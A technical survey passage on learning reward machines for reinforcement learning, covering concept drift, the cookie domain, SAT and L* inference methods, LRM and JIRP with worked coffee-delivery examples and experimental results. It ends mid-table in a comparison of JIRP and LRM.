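In research on learning from data streams, *concept drift* is a change that makes a learned model out of date. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two forms. In *virtual drift*, the model receives new inputs, but the correct answers for earlier inputs stay the same. In *real drift*, the correct answer changes for inputs the model has already received. The two can occur together.

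For a reward machine, the input is a sequence of labels and the correct answer is the reward that sequence earns. The blocked corridor is virtual drift, because the robot takes new routes but each sequence of labels still earns the same reward. The reward cut and the mail requirement are real drift. The faulty coffee detector is also real drift if one looks only at the labels, even though the same deliveries are still rewarded.

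Virtual drift can still reveal an error in a learned machine. Suppose the agent has learned the 2018 version of the coffee task, but the true rule is the 2020 version. The two versions differ only in how they treat an office cell that also holds a decoration, so the error stays hidden until someone puts a vase in the office doorway. The machine then predicts a reward of 1 for a delivery, but the agent earns 0, which gives it a counterexample even though no rule has changed.

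After virtual drift, the agent's stored traces are all still correct and it can add the new trace to them, but after real drift some of them are wrong. Cossu and colleagues therefore consider forgetting desirable when new data contradicts old data. The agent can't tell from one counterexample which kind of drift has occurred, so it needs more evidence to detect a rule change.

Work on changing environments usually uses broader categories. *NS-Gym*, a simulation toolkit, classifies changes by what changes, how it changes, whether the agent can detect the change and whether it can know the new value. Of the ten earlier models it lists, three let only the rewards change, three only the transition probabilities, and four both. In this scheme, the mail requirement and the cut to 0.5 are both reward changes, although the first requires a larger machine and the second only one new number.

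### The cookie domain

Some environments look unstable even though their rules never change. The standard example is the cookie domain from *Learning Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Waldie et al., 2021). Three rooms open onto a hallway. Pressing a button in the orange room makes a cookie appear at random in the green or the blue room. The agent earns a reward of 1 for eating the cookie and can then press the button again. If it presses the button before eating, a new cookie replaces the old one. The agent sees only the room it is in.

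An agent without memory sometimes finds a cookie in the green room and sometimes doesn't, for no reason it can see. A fixed reward machine with four states accounts for this.

| Machine state | What the agent knows | What changes the state |
|---|---|---|
| u₀ | There is no cookie | Pressing the button leads to u₁ |
| u₁ | The cookie is in the green or the blue room | Seeing it in green, or finding blue empty, leads to u₂; seeing it in blue, or finding green empty, leads to u₃ |
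| u₂ | The cookie is in the green room | Eating it leads to u₀; pressing the button leads to u₁ |
| u₃ | The cookie is in the blue room | Eating it leads to u₀; pressing the button leads to u₁ |

This machine serves mainly as memory. A one-state machine would predict every reward, because eating a cookie always earns 1, but it wouldn't help the agent find the cookie.

Toro Icarte and colleagues call a machine *perfect* if the current observation o, machine state u and action a predict the next observation and reward as well as the whole history does:

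Pr(oₜ₊₁, rₜ | o₀, a₀, …, oₜ, aₜ) = Pr(oₜ₊₁, rₜ | oₜ, uₜ, aₜ)

A perfect machine provably exists if the agent can reach only finitely many *belief states*. A belief state assigns a probability to each possible hidden situation, given the agent's history. In the cookie domain, the machine has one state for each of the four possible beliefs about the cookie: it doesn't exist, it is equally likely to be in either room, it is certainly in the green room, or it is certainly in the blue room.

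A machine that serves as memory can break when the environment's behaviour changes, even if the rewards stay the same. If the cookie can also land in a third room, the machine needs eight states instead of four, because it has to record which rooms the agent has ruled out. If the cookie only starts to land in the green room nine times out of ten, four states are still enough, and the agent just needs to learn to check the green room first.

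Toro Icarte and colleagues also describe a room with an invisible force that usually pushes the agent down when it tries to move up. A button turns the force on and off. A machine with two states, "force on" and "force off", makes this behaviour predictable. However, their learning method might not find this machine, because the force changes only how often labels follow each other, and the method uses only information about which labels can follow each other.

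### Boone and Rens on "non-stationary observations"

Boone and Rens, in *Learning Optimal Behavior in Environments with Non-stationary Observations* (2022), formalise this kind of apparent change. In their version of the cookie domain, the rooms are blue, red and yellow, and the agent has to use a "look" action to see whether a cookie is present. Their labelling function gives a set of possible observations for each action and state, instead of the usual single observation, and the history determines which one occurs. For example, looking in the blue room gives either "empty blue" or "cookie in blue".

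The definition fits the cookie domain only if the history includes where the cookie landed. The agent can't see this, so after it presses the button, as far as it can tell, it has an even chance of finding the cookie in the first place it looks.

Boone and Rens extend ARM, a learning algorithm that Rens, Raskin and colleagues introduced in *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (2020). ARM assumes that the agent knows the environment's states and transition probabilities but not its rewards. It uses query-based learning, in which the algorithm repeatedly selects a sequence of observations and the agent plans how to produce that sequence to find out which rewards it earns. The original algorithm fails in the cookie domain for two reasons.

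Some queries contain sequences that can't occur. For example, no sequence can start with "cookie in red", because there is no cookie until the agent presses the button. Boone and Rens wrote a function by hand that inserts the missing observations, in this case "button pressed". Writing such a function requires knowing which sequences are impossible and what to insert where. The resulting machine also contains transitions that can never happen, which makes it harder to interpret but doesn't affect the policy.

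Other queries depend on chance. To plan a sequence of observations, ARM builds a temporary MDP whose states also record how many of the required observations the agent has made. If the query needs a cookie in the red room and the cookie lands in the blue one, the original algorithm loops forever. The extension keeps building temporary MDPs until one contains the whole sequence. If the cookie is equally likely to land in either room, independently each time, a query that needs it in a particular room after each of three button presses will take eight attempts on average.

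Boone and Rens report that the extended algorithm learned the perfect four-state machine and the original did not. They tested only the cookie domain and gave no figures for queries, steps or running time. The method needs a labelling function with a known structure and no random errors. As in Rens and colleagues' work, the agent must also be able to reset the environment at any time. The method keeps ARM's guarantee that, if an expert names a value below the optimal one, the algorithm will, with probability 1, eventually learn a machine whose best policy achieves at least that value.

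Although the paper's title includes the word "non-stationary", the rules for the button and the cookie stay the same throughout the experiment, so the experiment provides no evidence about how the algorithm handles a lasting change.

### Folding recurring modes into one machine

Some rules change back and forth. Suppose the robot must take coffee to the office by day and to the guard's desk at night. An agent that revises its machine at every switch has to relearn old rules. A single machine can instead contain both sets of rules, as long as the agent can tell which applies.

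If every label at night contains the event n ("it is night"), two active states are still enough. From "coffee in hand", the machine gives the reward at the office if n is absent and at the guard's desk if n is present. If the agent observes only the switch itself, such as the lights going off, the machine's states must also record the mode (day or night). The machine then needs four active states, one for each combination of mode and coffee or no coffee. Because the machine restarts in u₀ at the beginning of each episode, a night that lasts for several episodes requires the agent to carry the mode over or observe it again at the start of each one.

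Modes can affect movement as well as rewards. If a corridor is locked at night, QRM should not use daytime steps through that corridor to update the Q-values of night states.

The theory of *regular decision processes* gives a general condition for folding. In such a process, both the rewards and the transition probabilities can depend on the history, but only in ways that finite automata can compute (*Efficient PAC Reinforcement Learning in Regular Decision Processes*, 2021). *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (2026) uses a version in which observations may be random, but the history fully determines the automaton's state. Recurring modes therefore fit into one machine if the agent can work out the current mode from its history with finite memory.

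Hidden modes do not meet this condition. In *An Environment Model for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, Choi, Yeung and Zhang study environments that switch at random between a few modes the agent can't observe, such as rush hour and quiet periods for a lift. One can always combine mode and state into one larger model, but the agent still sees only part of the combined state. In their traffic-light example, 8 states and 3 modes combine into 24 hidden states. By their formulas, the combined model has 1,152 parameters, while a model that keeps modes and states separate has 393.

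A finite reward machine can only approximate such an environment. Suppose the rules switch between day and night with probability 0.1 at every step, and the agent has just confirmed that the day rules apply. The probability that they still apply is 0.9 after one step, 0.82 after two and 0.756 after three, and it approaches 0.5 without ever reaching it. Each value gives a different prediction for the next delivery, and a finite machine has too few states to represent them all. A machine that remembers only the last confirmed mode may still be enough for a good policy.

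Folding also fails if the mode depends on an unbounded count, such as when the night rules apply until deliveries have caught up with orders. That requires a machine with counters, like those of Bester and colleagues. Choi and colleagues consider learning impossible if the changes follow no pattern. Even when there is a pattern, a learned machine can't contain a rule that the agent has never encountered, so the agent has to revise its machine the first time the office asks for mail.

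## Finding a machine that fits recorded experience

An agent without a correct reward machine can search for one that fits its recorded traces. Many different machines fit any finite set of traces, so a search method needs a rule for choosing among them. Some methods use a fixed set of traces, while others collect new ones.

### The smallest machine that fits the rewards

In *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019) look for the machine with the fewest states that reproduces every recorded reward. Without this preference, a learner could return a machine with one state per label sequence, which fits the records but predicts nothing about new sequences.

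The search is small enough to do by hand for four traces from the coffee task, leaving out decorations for now.

| Trace | Labels | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {o} | 0 |
| 2 | { }, {c}, {o} | 0, 0, 1 |
| 3 | { }, {o} | 0, 0 |
| 4 | {c}, { }, {o} | 0, 0, 1 |

The search starts with one state, u₀. Trace 1 requires the label {o} to earn 0 in u₀, and trace 2 requires it to earn 1, so no machine with one state fits both.

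We now allow a second state, u₁. Since {o} earns 0 in u₀, the machine must be in u₁ when trace 2 earns its reward. Either the empty label leaves it in u₀ and coffee moves it to u₁, or the empty label moves it to u₁ and coffee keeps it there. The second machine is wrong, because it rewards an agent that waits one step and then enters the office without coffee. Both machines have two states and fit traces 1 and 2, so a preference for small machines can't exclude the second, but trace 3 does.

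The first three traces also fit a machine in which coffee goes cold after one step, so that the empty label sends u₁ back to u₀. Trace 4 rules out that machine. The traces still don't determine every entry. None continues after an office visit without coffee, so the machine could move to any state at that point. If the solver also has to fill in the entries for decorations, it can choose any reward and any next state, and a wrong choice stays in the machine until a new trace contradicts it.

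A third state is needed if breaking a decoration doesn't end the episode but makes all later deliveries worthless. Suppose the agent records {d}, {o} with rewards 0, 0 and {d}, {c}, {o} with rewards 0, 0, 0. With two states, the first trace means that {d} leaves the machine in u₀, the only state where reaching the office earns nothing. Coffee then moves it to u₁, where reaching the office earns 1, but the reward in the second trace is 0. The search therefore moves on to three states and finds a machine with a "failed" state.

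### Handing the search to a solver

For larger problems, Xu and colleagues use a SAT solver, a program that finds true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula or proves that none exist. They build one formula for each number of states k, starting with k = 1. The formula has a solution exactly when some machine with k states fits all the traces, so the first solution gives a smallest machine.

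Krug and Neider write out such an encoding in detail. Adapted to ordinary labels, it uses three kinds of variables:

- d(p, σ, q) is true if label σ moves the machine from state p to state q;
- x(e, t, p) is true if the machine is in state p after t steps of trace e;
- o(p, σ) is the reward for label σ in state p.

The formula requires exactly one next state for each state and label, and exactly one current state at each step, beginning with u₀. For each step of a trace with label σ and reward r, it also requires

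x(e, t, p) and d(p, σ, q) ⇒ x(e, t+1, q) and o(p, σ) = r.

For the four coffee traces with two states and three labels, this gives 12 variables of the first kind, 26 of the second and 6 of the third. Because the rewards are numbers, Krug and Neider use an SMT solver, which extends SAT solving to arithmetic.

The number of candidates grows quickly. Four states and eight labels allow 4³², or about 18 billion billion, transition functions. A solver can exclude most of them without checking each one, but the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

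Xu and colleagues therefore also offer a faster method, RPNI-RM. It first builds a tree with one state for each distinct beginning of a trace, which makes nine states for the four coffee traces. It then merges pairs of states, undoing any merge that contradicts a recorded reward. On the coffee traces, this also produces a two-state machine. The running time grows only polynomially with the amount of data, but the result isn't always the smallest machine.

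The guarantee that the agent eventually finds a machine with the right rewards depends on always choosing a smallest machine that fits the traces. The true machine fits every trace, so a smallest fitting machine never has more states than the true one. That leaves finitely many candidates, and each new counterexample permanently rules out the current one, so eventually no wrong machines remain. RPNI-RM may return larger machines, so this argument doesn't cover it. The experiments used RPNI-RM anyway, and the agents still learned good policies. In a driving task, the final machine in a typical run looked different from the true one but gave the same rewards for every label sequence that could occur on the map.

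The guarantee also requires episodes of 2ⁿ⁺¹(m + 1) − 1 steps, where n is the number of environment states and m is the number of machine states. For 165 positions and two machine states, that is about 3 × 10⁵⁰ steps. This is a worst-case bound, and episodes of 100 to 1,000 steps were enough in the experiments.

### A machine that predicts what comes next

In the cookie domain, the smallest machine has one state and predicts every reward, but it can't help the agent find the cookie.

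Toro Icarte and colleagues considered choosing the machine whose best policy earns the most reward. In the cookie domain, three states are enough for this: one for pressing the button, one for checking the blue room, and one for going to the green room if the blue room is empty. But comparing machines this way requires learning a policy for each candidate, which they judged would take too much computation.

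They look instead for a perfect machine, which predicts as well as the whole history does, and prove that its optimal policies are also optimal for the original task. Estimating the probabilities of every observation and reward would be costly, especially if the observations are images, so their method, LRM (learned reward machines), only asks which labels can follow which. It chooses the machine that minimises

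Σᵢ Σₜ log |N(uᵢ,ₜ, σᵢ,ₜ)|

where σᵢ,ₜ is the label at step t of trace i, and uᵢ,ₜ is the machine state after reading it. N(u, σ) is the set of labels that ever come right after σ in the data while the machine is in state u, and |N(u, σ)| is the size of that set. The user sets the maximum number of states. The logarithm comes from treating all the labels in the set as equally likely. If five labels can follow, each has a probability of 1/5, and the step costs log 5.

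Suppose the agent starts in the hallway of the cookie domain, presses the button, returns to the hallway, finds the blue room empty and returns to the hallway again. A one-state machine allows five labels to follow the hallway each time: the orange room, and the green and blue rooms with or without a cookie. The four-state machine rules out some of these labels.

| Time in the hallway | Possible next labels, one state | Possible next labels, four states |
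|---|---|---|
| Before pressing the button | 5 | 3 |
| After pressing the button | 5 | 5 |
| After finding the blue room empty | 5 | 3 |

With natural logarithms, these three steps give the one-state machine a score of 4.83 and the four-state machine a score of 3.81. LRM selects the machine with the lower score, which here is the one with memory.

Given unlimited traces from an agent that keeps trying every action, every perfect machine within the size limit minimises the sum. However, an imperfect machine can also minimise it, as in the room with the invisible force.

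The coffee task exposes a different weakness, deduced here from the formula rather than observed in an experiment. Carrying coffee doesn't affect which labels can come next, so a one-state machine scores as well as the true machine. LRM fills in the rewards after the search, using the average observed reward for each state and label. If a quarter of office visits deliver coffee, the one-state machine predicts a reward of 0.25 for every visit. Adding an event for "received a reward" would solve this, because the machine would then need to remember whether the agent has coffee to predict that event. The labels in the cookie domain already include an event for eating a cookie.

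### Which solver finds the best machine

Toro Icarte and colleagues tested four ways to minimise the LRM sum. Integer programming and constraint programming are exact methods, which can prove that a solution is the best possible if they have enough time. Local search starts from a random machine, tries every change to a single transition, and makes the best one. When no change helps, it restarts from another random machine. Tabu search also changes one transition at a time, but keeps a list of recent machines that it may not revisit, which helps it get past machines that no single change improves.

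Before the search, they compressed the traces by removing consecutive repeats of a label. This reduced a million steps in the cookie domain to about 49,000. Compression is safe only if a repeated label carries no new information. In the driving task of Xu and colleagues, a car on an ordinary road must stop at an intersection for exactly one time step. After compression, a legal one-step stop would look the same as an illegal two-step stop.

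The comparison covered the cookie domain and two similar tasks, one about following symbols and one about finding keys. The data sets had between a thousand and a million steps, and the limit on machine size was either 5 or 10 states. This gave 120 problem instances, each with a 10-minute time limit. The table shows how often each method found the best solution of the four. Ties count for every method involved, so the rows add up to more than the number of instances.

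| Steps in the data | Instances | Local search | Constraint programming | Integer programming | Tabu search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 10 | 29 | 30 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 30 | 18 | 21 | 8 | 8 |
| 100,000 | 30 | 27 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| 1,000,000 | 30 | 30 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 120 | 85 | 60 | 38 | 28 |

The exact methods won on small data sets, and local search won on large ones. Tabu search won least often but often came second, and its average score was close to that of local search and better than those of both exact methods. Better programming doesn't explain the search methods' strong results, because both were simple Python programs, while the exact methods ran on commercial solvers.

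Agents that used the learned machines reached an optimal policy in the cookie domain and came close in the symbol task. Three standard deep learning methods with neural network memory made little progress in any of the three tasks, even though the comparison used their best result from 30 runs and only the median result for LRM.

### Asking for the missing traces

In the coffee example, traces 3 and 4 each excluded a wrong machine, but the agent was lucky to have them. Angluin's L* algorithm, from 1987, asks for the traces it needs. Rens and Raskin (2020), in *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs*, describe it as a game between a learner and a teacher who knows the true machine. The learner can ask two kinds of question:

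- In a *membership query*, it names a sequence of labels, and the teacher gives the rewards for that sequence.
- In an *equivalence query*, it proposes a complete machine, and the teacher either confirms it or gives a counterexample.

L* stores the answers in an *observation table*. Each row stands for a sequence of labels so far, and each column for a possible continuation. The entries are the rewards for the continuation. This is the table for the coffee task without decorations:

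| Labels so far | Next label { } | Next label {c} | Next label {o} |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| { } | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {o} | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {c} | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| {c}, { } | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| {c}, {c} | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Sequences with identical rows share a machine state. This table has two different rows, so the machine has two states. Before L* proposes a machine, the table has to be *closed* and *consistent*. It is closed if adding one label to the sequence for a known state never produces a new kind of row. It is consistent if adding the same label to two sequences with identical rows always produces two sequences with identical rows. To fill in this table, the learner had to ask for traces 3 and 4.

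The number of queries grows only polynomially with the size of the machine, the number of labels and the length of the counterexamples. The theory assumes that the teacher answers at once, but a reinforcement learning agent has to find the answers by acting. To answer a membership query, it must produce the exact sequence of labels in the query, which is difficult if its actions sometimes fail. To answer an equivalence query, it would need to know the true machine already.

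The agent of Rens and colleagues knows the transition probabilities. To answer a membership query, it computes the plan most likely to produce the queried sequence of labels, or the plan that needs the fewest steps on average. It then follows the plan, restarting whenever a wrong label appears. If each attempt succeeds with a probability of 0.1, the agent needs 22 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of success. In place of equivalence queries, an expert specifies a value that a good policy should achieve. If the best policy for the proposed machine achieves less, the agent acts at random until it finds a counterexample. Otherwise, it follows the policy and checks for wrong predictions.

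The agent learned the correct machine in all three test tasks, which involved hunting for treasure, delivering mail and doughnuts, and visiting cells in the right order. It needed an average of 835, 6,060 and 850 membership queries respectively. In the delivery task, its machine was smaller than the one the experimenters had written but gave the same rewards. The average numbers of counterexamples were 509, 152 and 248. These are surprisingly high, because the paper proves that L* needs at most as many equivalence queries as the true machine has states. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

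Gaon and Brafman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, use L* without knowing the transition probabilities. Their agent tries to produce each sequence. They prove that it eventually learns an optimal policy if it keeps trying until it succeeds. But in their implementation, it gives up after a fixed number of attempts and records the sequence as unrewarded. This can put false answers into the table, so the proof doesn't cover the implementation.

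EDSM merges states, as RPNI-RM does, but starts with the merges that have the most evidence. In the first test comparing L* with EDSM, the agent chose among several levers and earned a reward for pulling them in a certain order. It could produce any sequence at will, and L* did much better than EDSM.

The second test was a 5 × 5 grid with fruit to pick and stains to clean. Moves went in the intended direction only 60 per cent of the time, and the fruit and stains started in random places. The automaton also read complete environment states instead of a few labels, which made each sequence harder to reproduce. If each step of a ten-step sequence succeeds with probability 0.6, the whole sequence succeeds about once in 165 attempts. L* failed when the agent was rewarded for picking fruit after cleaning all the stains, while EDSM led to good policies. When the reward was for picking fruit right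 after two moves to the right, L* found the optimal policy and EDSM did not. L* therefore seems to work best when the rewarded sequences are short and easy to produce.

### Learning the machine as a set of rules

*Induction of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2020) uses inductive logic programming, which learns logical rules from examples. The solver, ILASP, receives the traces, background rules that describe how an automaton reads a trace, and a list of candidate transition rules. It returns the shortest set of transition rules that explains every trace.

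The method sorts traces into three groups. The automaton must accept traces that reach the goal, such as {c}, {o}. It must reject traces that end in failure, such as {c}, { }, {d}. It must neither accept nor reject unfinished traces, such as { }, {o}. If no set of rules satisfies all the examples, the learner adds a state and tries again.

A learned rule might be "move from u₀ to u₁ if c is true and d is false". This rule covers both {c} and {c, o}, even if the agent has never seen the second label. A method that learns a separate entry for each label would have to guess which transition {c, o} triggers. The preference for short rules helps the machine generalise to new labels, but a short rule can be wrong. If the agent has never seen a decoration, the recorded experience doesn't require ILASP to include "d is false".

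The automaton records only success and failure, so it can't represent a reward machine that gives different rewards for different deliveries. In the version without noise, the rules must fit every example, so no set of rules works if the same label sequence succeeds once and fails once.

### Learning without a hand-made labelling function

All the methods described so far need someone to choose in advance the events, or at least the symbols the machine reads. Two papers from 2026 present methods that don't need a hand-made labelling function.

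Krug and Neider's algorithm LSRM learns their *symbolic reward machines*, which have conditions on the raw environment state in place of labels. In the simpler version, the user supplies a list of possible conditions, and the solver decides where to use them. In the other version, the user supplies only a template, such as a box with unknown edges:

a ≤ x < b and c ≤ y < d

The solver chooses the numbers along with the transitions. It might find the box that contains the coffee machine, 3 ≤ x < 4 and 7 ≤ y < 8, even though its input doesn't mention coffee machines. Like the search by Xu and colleagues, it looks for the machine with the fewest states that fits all the counterexamples. The user sets how many conditions each state may have.

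The conditions on two transitions out of the same state must never be true together, or more than one transition would apply. Checking this for every point in the environment would slow the solver down badly. Krug and Neider avoid the check by defining each condition as "inside this box and outside all the others". When a state has no transition for some part of the environment, the algorithm adds one that stays in the same state and gives a reward of 0.

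In experiments on discrete and continuous tasks, the method outperformed standard reinforcement learning and matched existing reward machine methods, which need labels. Krug and Neider prove that the version with a given list of conditions eventually finds a machine with the right rewards, provided that the list is sufficient and the agent sees every sequence of environment states infinitely often. A continuous environment can't meet the second requirement. Data from a continuous environment also leave the edges of a box uncertain. For example, if positions 3.2 and 3.8 earn a reward and 2.9 and 4.1 do not, the left edge could be anywhere between 2.9 and 3.2.

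A symbolic machine, whose conditions are learned on raw states, breaks under different environment changes than a machine with labels. It handles a new badge reader more easily, because the solver can add a condition that bounds the reader's coordinates without needing a new event. But if someone moves the coffee machine, the symbolic machine needs repair because its conditions contain the old coordinates, while the machine with labels stays correct as long as the detector still works.

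*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* uses neither labels nor rewards. Instead, the learner watches another agent that already performs the task well. The learner knows the environment's transition probabilities and how likely that agent is to take each action after each sequence of environment states.

For example, in the middle of the corridor the expert goes west before it has coffee and east afterwards, so the machine must be in different states after the two histories. Each such pair of histories becomes a constraint for a SAT solver, which finds the labelling function and the transition function together. A separate method from earlier work then finds rewards that explain the behaviour.

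The paper proves that histories of up to |S| × u² steps contain all the information the solver can use, where |S| is the number of environment states and u is the maximum number of machine states. For 165 positions and two machine states, that is 660 steps. This is far below Xu and colleagues' bound, partly because the learner sees the exact environment states, not just labels. The number of possible histories of that length is still enormous, so the method asks for longer histories a few at a time. The paper demonstrates this on several grid worlds.

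Several reward machines can lead to the same behaviour, and the method can recover only one of them. If the expert acts the same way in two machine states, the learner has no reason to separate them. The method also assumes exact action probabilities, but in practice the learner would have to estimate them from a limited number of demonstrations.

### When the data come from two different machines

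Every method above assumes that one fixed machine produced all the data. Suppose the reward for a coffee delivery falls from 1 to 0.5 while the agent is collecting traces, and the learner uses the old and new traces together. The effects below follow from how the algorithms work, not from experiments.

| Method | Effect of mixing old and new traces |
|---|---|
| Smallest machine (SAT) | If the same label sequence appears with both rewards, no machine fits. Otherwise, the machine blames some other difference between the traces. |
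| RPNI-RM | If the same label sequence appears with both rewards, the method can't build its initial tree. |
| LRM | The choice of states ignores rewards. If the machine tracks the coffee and half the deliveries are old, it predicts 0.75 for each delivery. |
| L* | The table keeps its old answers, so a new answer can create a state that doesn't exist in either machine. |
| ILASP | Nothing changes if a delivery still counts as success. |
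| Symbolic reward machines | As for the smallest machine, but with sequences of environment states in place of labels. |
| Raw state trajectories | The method sees no rewards, so it notices the cut only if the expert behaves differently. |

The invented explanations are harder to notice than the contradictions. Suppose an old trace is {c}, {o} with a final reward of 1, and a new one is { }, {c}, {o} with a final reward of 0.5. A machine can fit both by halving the reward when the agent waits a step before fetching coffee. Similarly, if L* queries {c}, {o} before the reward is cut and {c}, { }, {o} afterward, it can add a state in which coffee is worth less after a one-step delay. A learner can find direct contradictions by comparing traces with the same labels, but it can't detect an invented explanation that fits all the data until a later trace contradicts it.

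## Revising the machine while the agent is still learning

An agent has to collect the traces it learns from, and its policy affects which traces it collects. Most learners therefore alternate between improving the policy and improving the machine. The agent acts under its hypothesis machine and compares what happens with the machine's predictions. When the two differ, it stores the trace as a counterexample, searches for a machine that fits its stored traces, and continues with the new one.

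### JIRP on the coffee task

Xu and colleagues call their version of this loop JIRP, for "joint inference of reward machines and policies". In each episode, the agent runs QRM under the hypothesis machine. It updates the Q-values of its current machine state with the reward it actually received, but the counterfactual updates for the other machine states use the hypothesis machine's rewards, which may be wrong.

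After the episode, JIRP runs the recorded labels through the machine. If the predicted rewards match the observed ones, it discards the trace. Otherwise, it stores the trace, finds a smallest machine that fits all the stored traces, and resets the Q-values.

The five-cell corridor is small enough to work through by hand. The robot starts in cell 1, one step east of the coffee machine and three steps west of the office. There are no decorations, and an episode ends after a delivery or after five steps. The first hypothesis machine has one state and predicts a reward of 0 for every label. These predictions are correct, and JIRP stores nothing, until the robot happens to deliver coffee.

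| Counterexample | Predicted rewards | Observed rewards | New hypothesis machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| {c}, { }, { }, { }, {o} | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | One state: the office always earns 1 |
| { }, { }, {o}, {o}, {o} | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | Two states: each empty label switches between them, and the office earns 1 only in the second |
| { }, { }, { }, {o}, {o} | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | Two states: coffee leads from the first to the second, and the office earns 1 only in the second |

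The first revision produces a bad machine because JIRP has discarded every earlier visit to the office without coffee. A machine with one state is enough to fit the only stored trace. The next visit to the office without coffee contradicts that machine.

Two machines with two states fit the first two counterexamples. One is correct, and the other predicts a reward at the office after an odd number of empty labels. The incorrect machine fits because the delivery had three empty labels and the failed visit had two. If the solver returns it, the counterfactual updates teach the robot to bump into a wall once and then walk to the office without coffee. When the robot tries this, it gets the third counterexample, which rules out the incorrect machine.

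One entry is still open, because the robot has never seen the label {c} twice in one episode. Suppose the solver fills it with a transition from "coffee in hand" back to "no coffee". In the resulting machine, a second {c} spoils the delivery. The shortest trace that refutes this is {c}, {c}, { }, { }, { }, {o}, which takes six steps, so the error is harmless while episodes are limited to five.

### The convergence theorem

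Xu and colleagues prove that JIRP converges to an optimal policy with probability 1 if the agent keeps taking random actions with some probability ε, the episodes are long enough, and every search returns a smallest machine that fits.

The proof first shows that every trace the environment can produce within one episode will eventually occur, because the agent takes each action with probability at least ε divided by the number of actions. As explained earlier, each counterexample rules out one machine and no hypothesis machine is larger than the true one, so the revisions must stop. If the last machine were still wrong about some possible sequence of labels, it would also be wrong about one short enough to occur in an episode, and the agent would eventually encounter that sequence. After the last revision, QRM converges as usual.

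The original theorem requires very long episodes: 191 steps for the corridor and about 3 × 10⁵⁰ for the office grid. Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, show that far fewer are enough. If two machines disagree about any possible sequence of labels, they disagree about one whose length is at most

(environment states) × (states of the first machine) × (states of the second machine).

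With two states in each machine, this gives 20 steps for the corridor and 660 for the office grid. If a shortest sequence on which the machines disagree were longer than the bound, the same combination of the agent's position and the two machines' states would occur before two different steps. Cutting out the steps between the two occurrences would leave a shorter sequence that is still possible and still ends in the same disagreement, which is a contradiction.

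The theorem also requires a true machine that never changes. JIRP never deletes a counterexample, and the limit on the hypothesis machine's size depends on the true machine fitting all of them. If the rules change, neither the old nor the new true machine is guaranteed to fit both the old and the new traces, so the hypothesis machine can grow larger than either. If two stored traces have the same labels but different rewards, no machine fits both, and a search that keeps adding states until one fits never ends.

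### JIRP in experiments

Xu and colleagues tested JIRP in 2019 with the faster RPNI-RM search, which the theorem doesn't cover. They compared it with two baselines over 10 runs. The first was Q-learning with an extra bit for each event to record whether it had occurred. The second was a hierarchical learner with a neural network for each subtask.

| Environment | JIRP | Baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Driving under right-of-way rules | Optimal within 100,000 steps | Near zero after up to 2 million steps |
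| Office grid, average of four tasks | Optimal within 150,000 steps | 60 per cent of the optimal reward within 200,000 steps |
| Minecraft-like grid, average of four tasks | Optimal within 400,000 steps | 50 per cent of the optimal reward within 600,000 steps |

The extra bits don't record the order of events or how often each one occurred. They are enough for the office task of fetching coffee and taking it to the office. But they can't properly represent the task of visiting the office, getting coffee, returning to the office and then going to the mail room, so the first baseline had little chance of succeeding at it. The experiments also didn't include an agent that knew the true machine, so we can't tell from them how much time JIRP lost by having to learn it.

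### The LRM loop

Toro Icarte and colleagues designed their loop for environments that the agent can only partly observe, such as the cookie domain. The agent first acts at random for 200,000 steps. LRM then searches for a machine with at most ten states and keeps the sets N(u, σ) that it used to score the machine.

During training, the agent checks whether each new label is in the set for the current machine state and the previous label. If it isn't, the agent adds the current trace to its data and searches again. It adopts the new machine only if that machine scores better on the enlarged data. It then ends the episode and learns a new policy from scratch.

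Suppose that, during the random steps, the agent never pressed the button while a cookie was already waiting. The learned machine might then not change state after such a press. Later, the agent sees a cookie in the green room, presses the button again and returns to find the green room empty. The machine is still in the state "cookie in the green room", where the label for an empty green room has never occurred, so the agent searches for a new machine. A machine that changes state after the second press now scores better, and the agent adopts it.

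Toro Icarte and colleagues also had to restrict QRM's counterfactual updates. The agent can't find a cookie in the green room if there is no cookie, so finding one should not change the Q-values for "no cookie". Their version updates a machine state only if the new label is in that state's set of possible labels. The rule doesn't help in the room with the invisible force, where the same labels are possible whether the force is on or off, so experience with the force on would still change the Q-values for "force off".

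### LRM in experiments

The 2021 experiments used three environments, each with three rooms joined by a hallway, in which each action had a 5 per cent chance of failing. The first was the cookie domain, with episodes of 5,000 steps. In the second, a sign in one room showed which symbol the agent should touch in another. Touching the right symbol gave a reward of 1, and touching a wrong one gave −1. In the third, the agent had to open two doors to reach coffee but could carry only one key at a time.

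Toro Icarte and colleagues combined LRM with two policy learners, deep QRM and DDQN (a standard form of Q-learning with neural networks). One baseline was DDQN with the last ten observations as its input. The other three were the policy-learning methods A3C, ACER and PPO, each with a recurrent neural network as memory. All the baselines also received the labels.

LRM did well in the cookie and symbol environments, while the baselines made little progress in any environment. In the keys environment, deep QRM ended with much better policies than DDQN on the same kind of learned machine. The comparison used the best of only 5 runs for the DDQN baseline, compared with 30 for the others. The baselines date from 2016 and 2017, so the results don't show how LRM would compare with newer methods.

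Deep QRM learned faster than DDQN but was less stable when LRM used tabu search, which tends to find worse machines than local search. Toro Icarte and colleagues suggest that QRM suffers more from a bad machine because it relies more on the machine's structure.

### Wrong rewards and unexpected labels

JIRP revises its machine when the machine predicts the wrong reward, and LRM considers a revision when it observes a label its machine did not predict. Each misses errors that the other would catch. The entries below follow from the two algorithms, not from an experiment.

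| What happens | JIRP | LRM |
|---|---|---|
| The office earns 0 without coffee, but the machine predicts 1 | Revises | Does not react |
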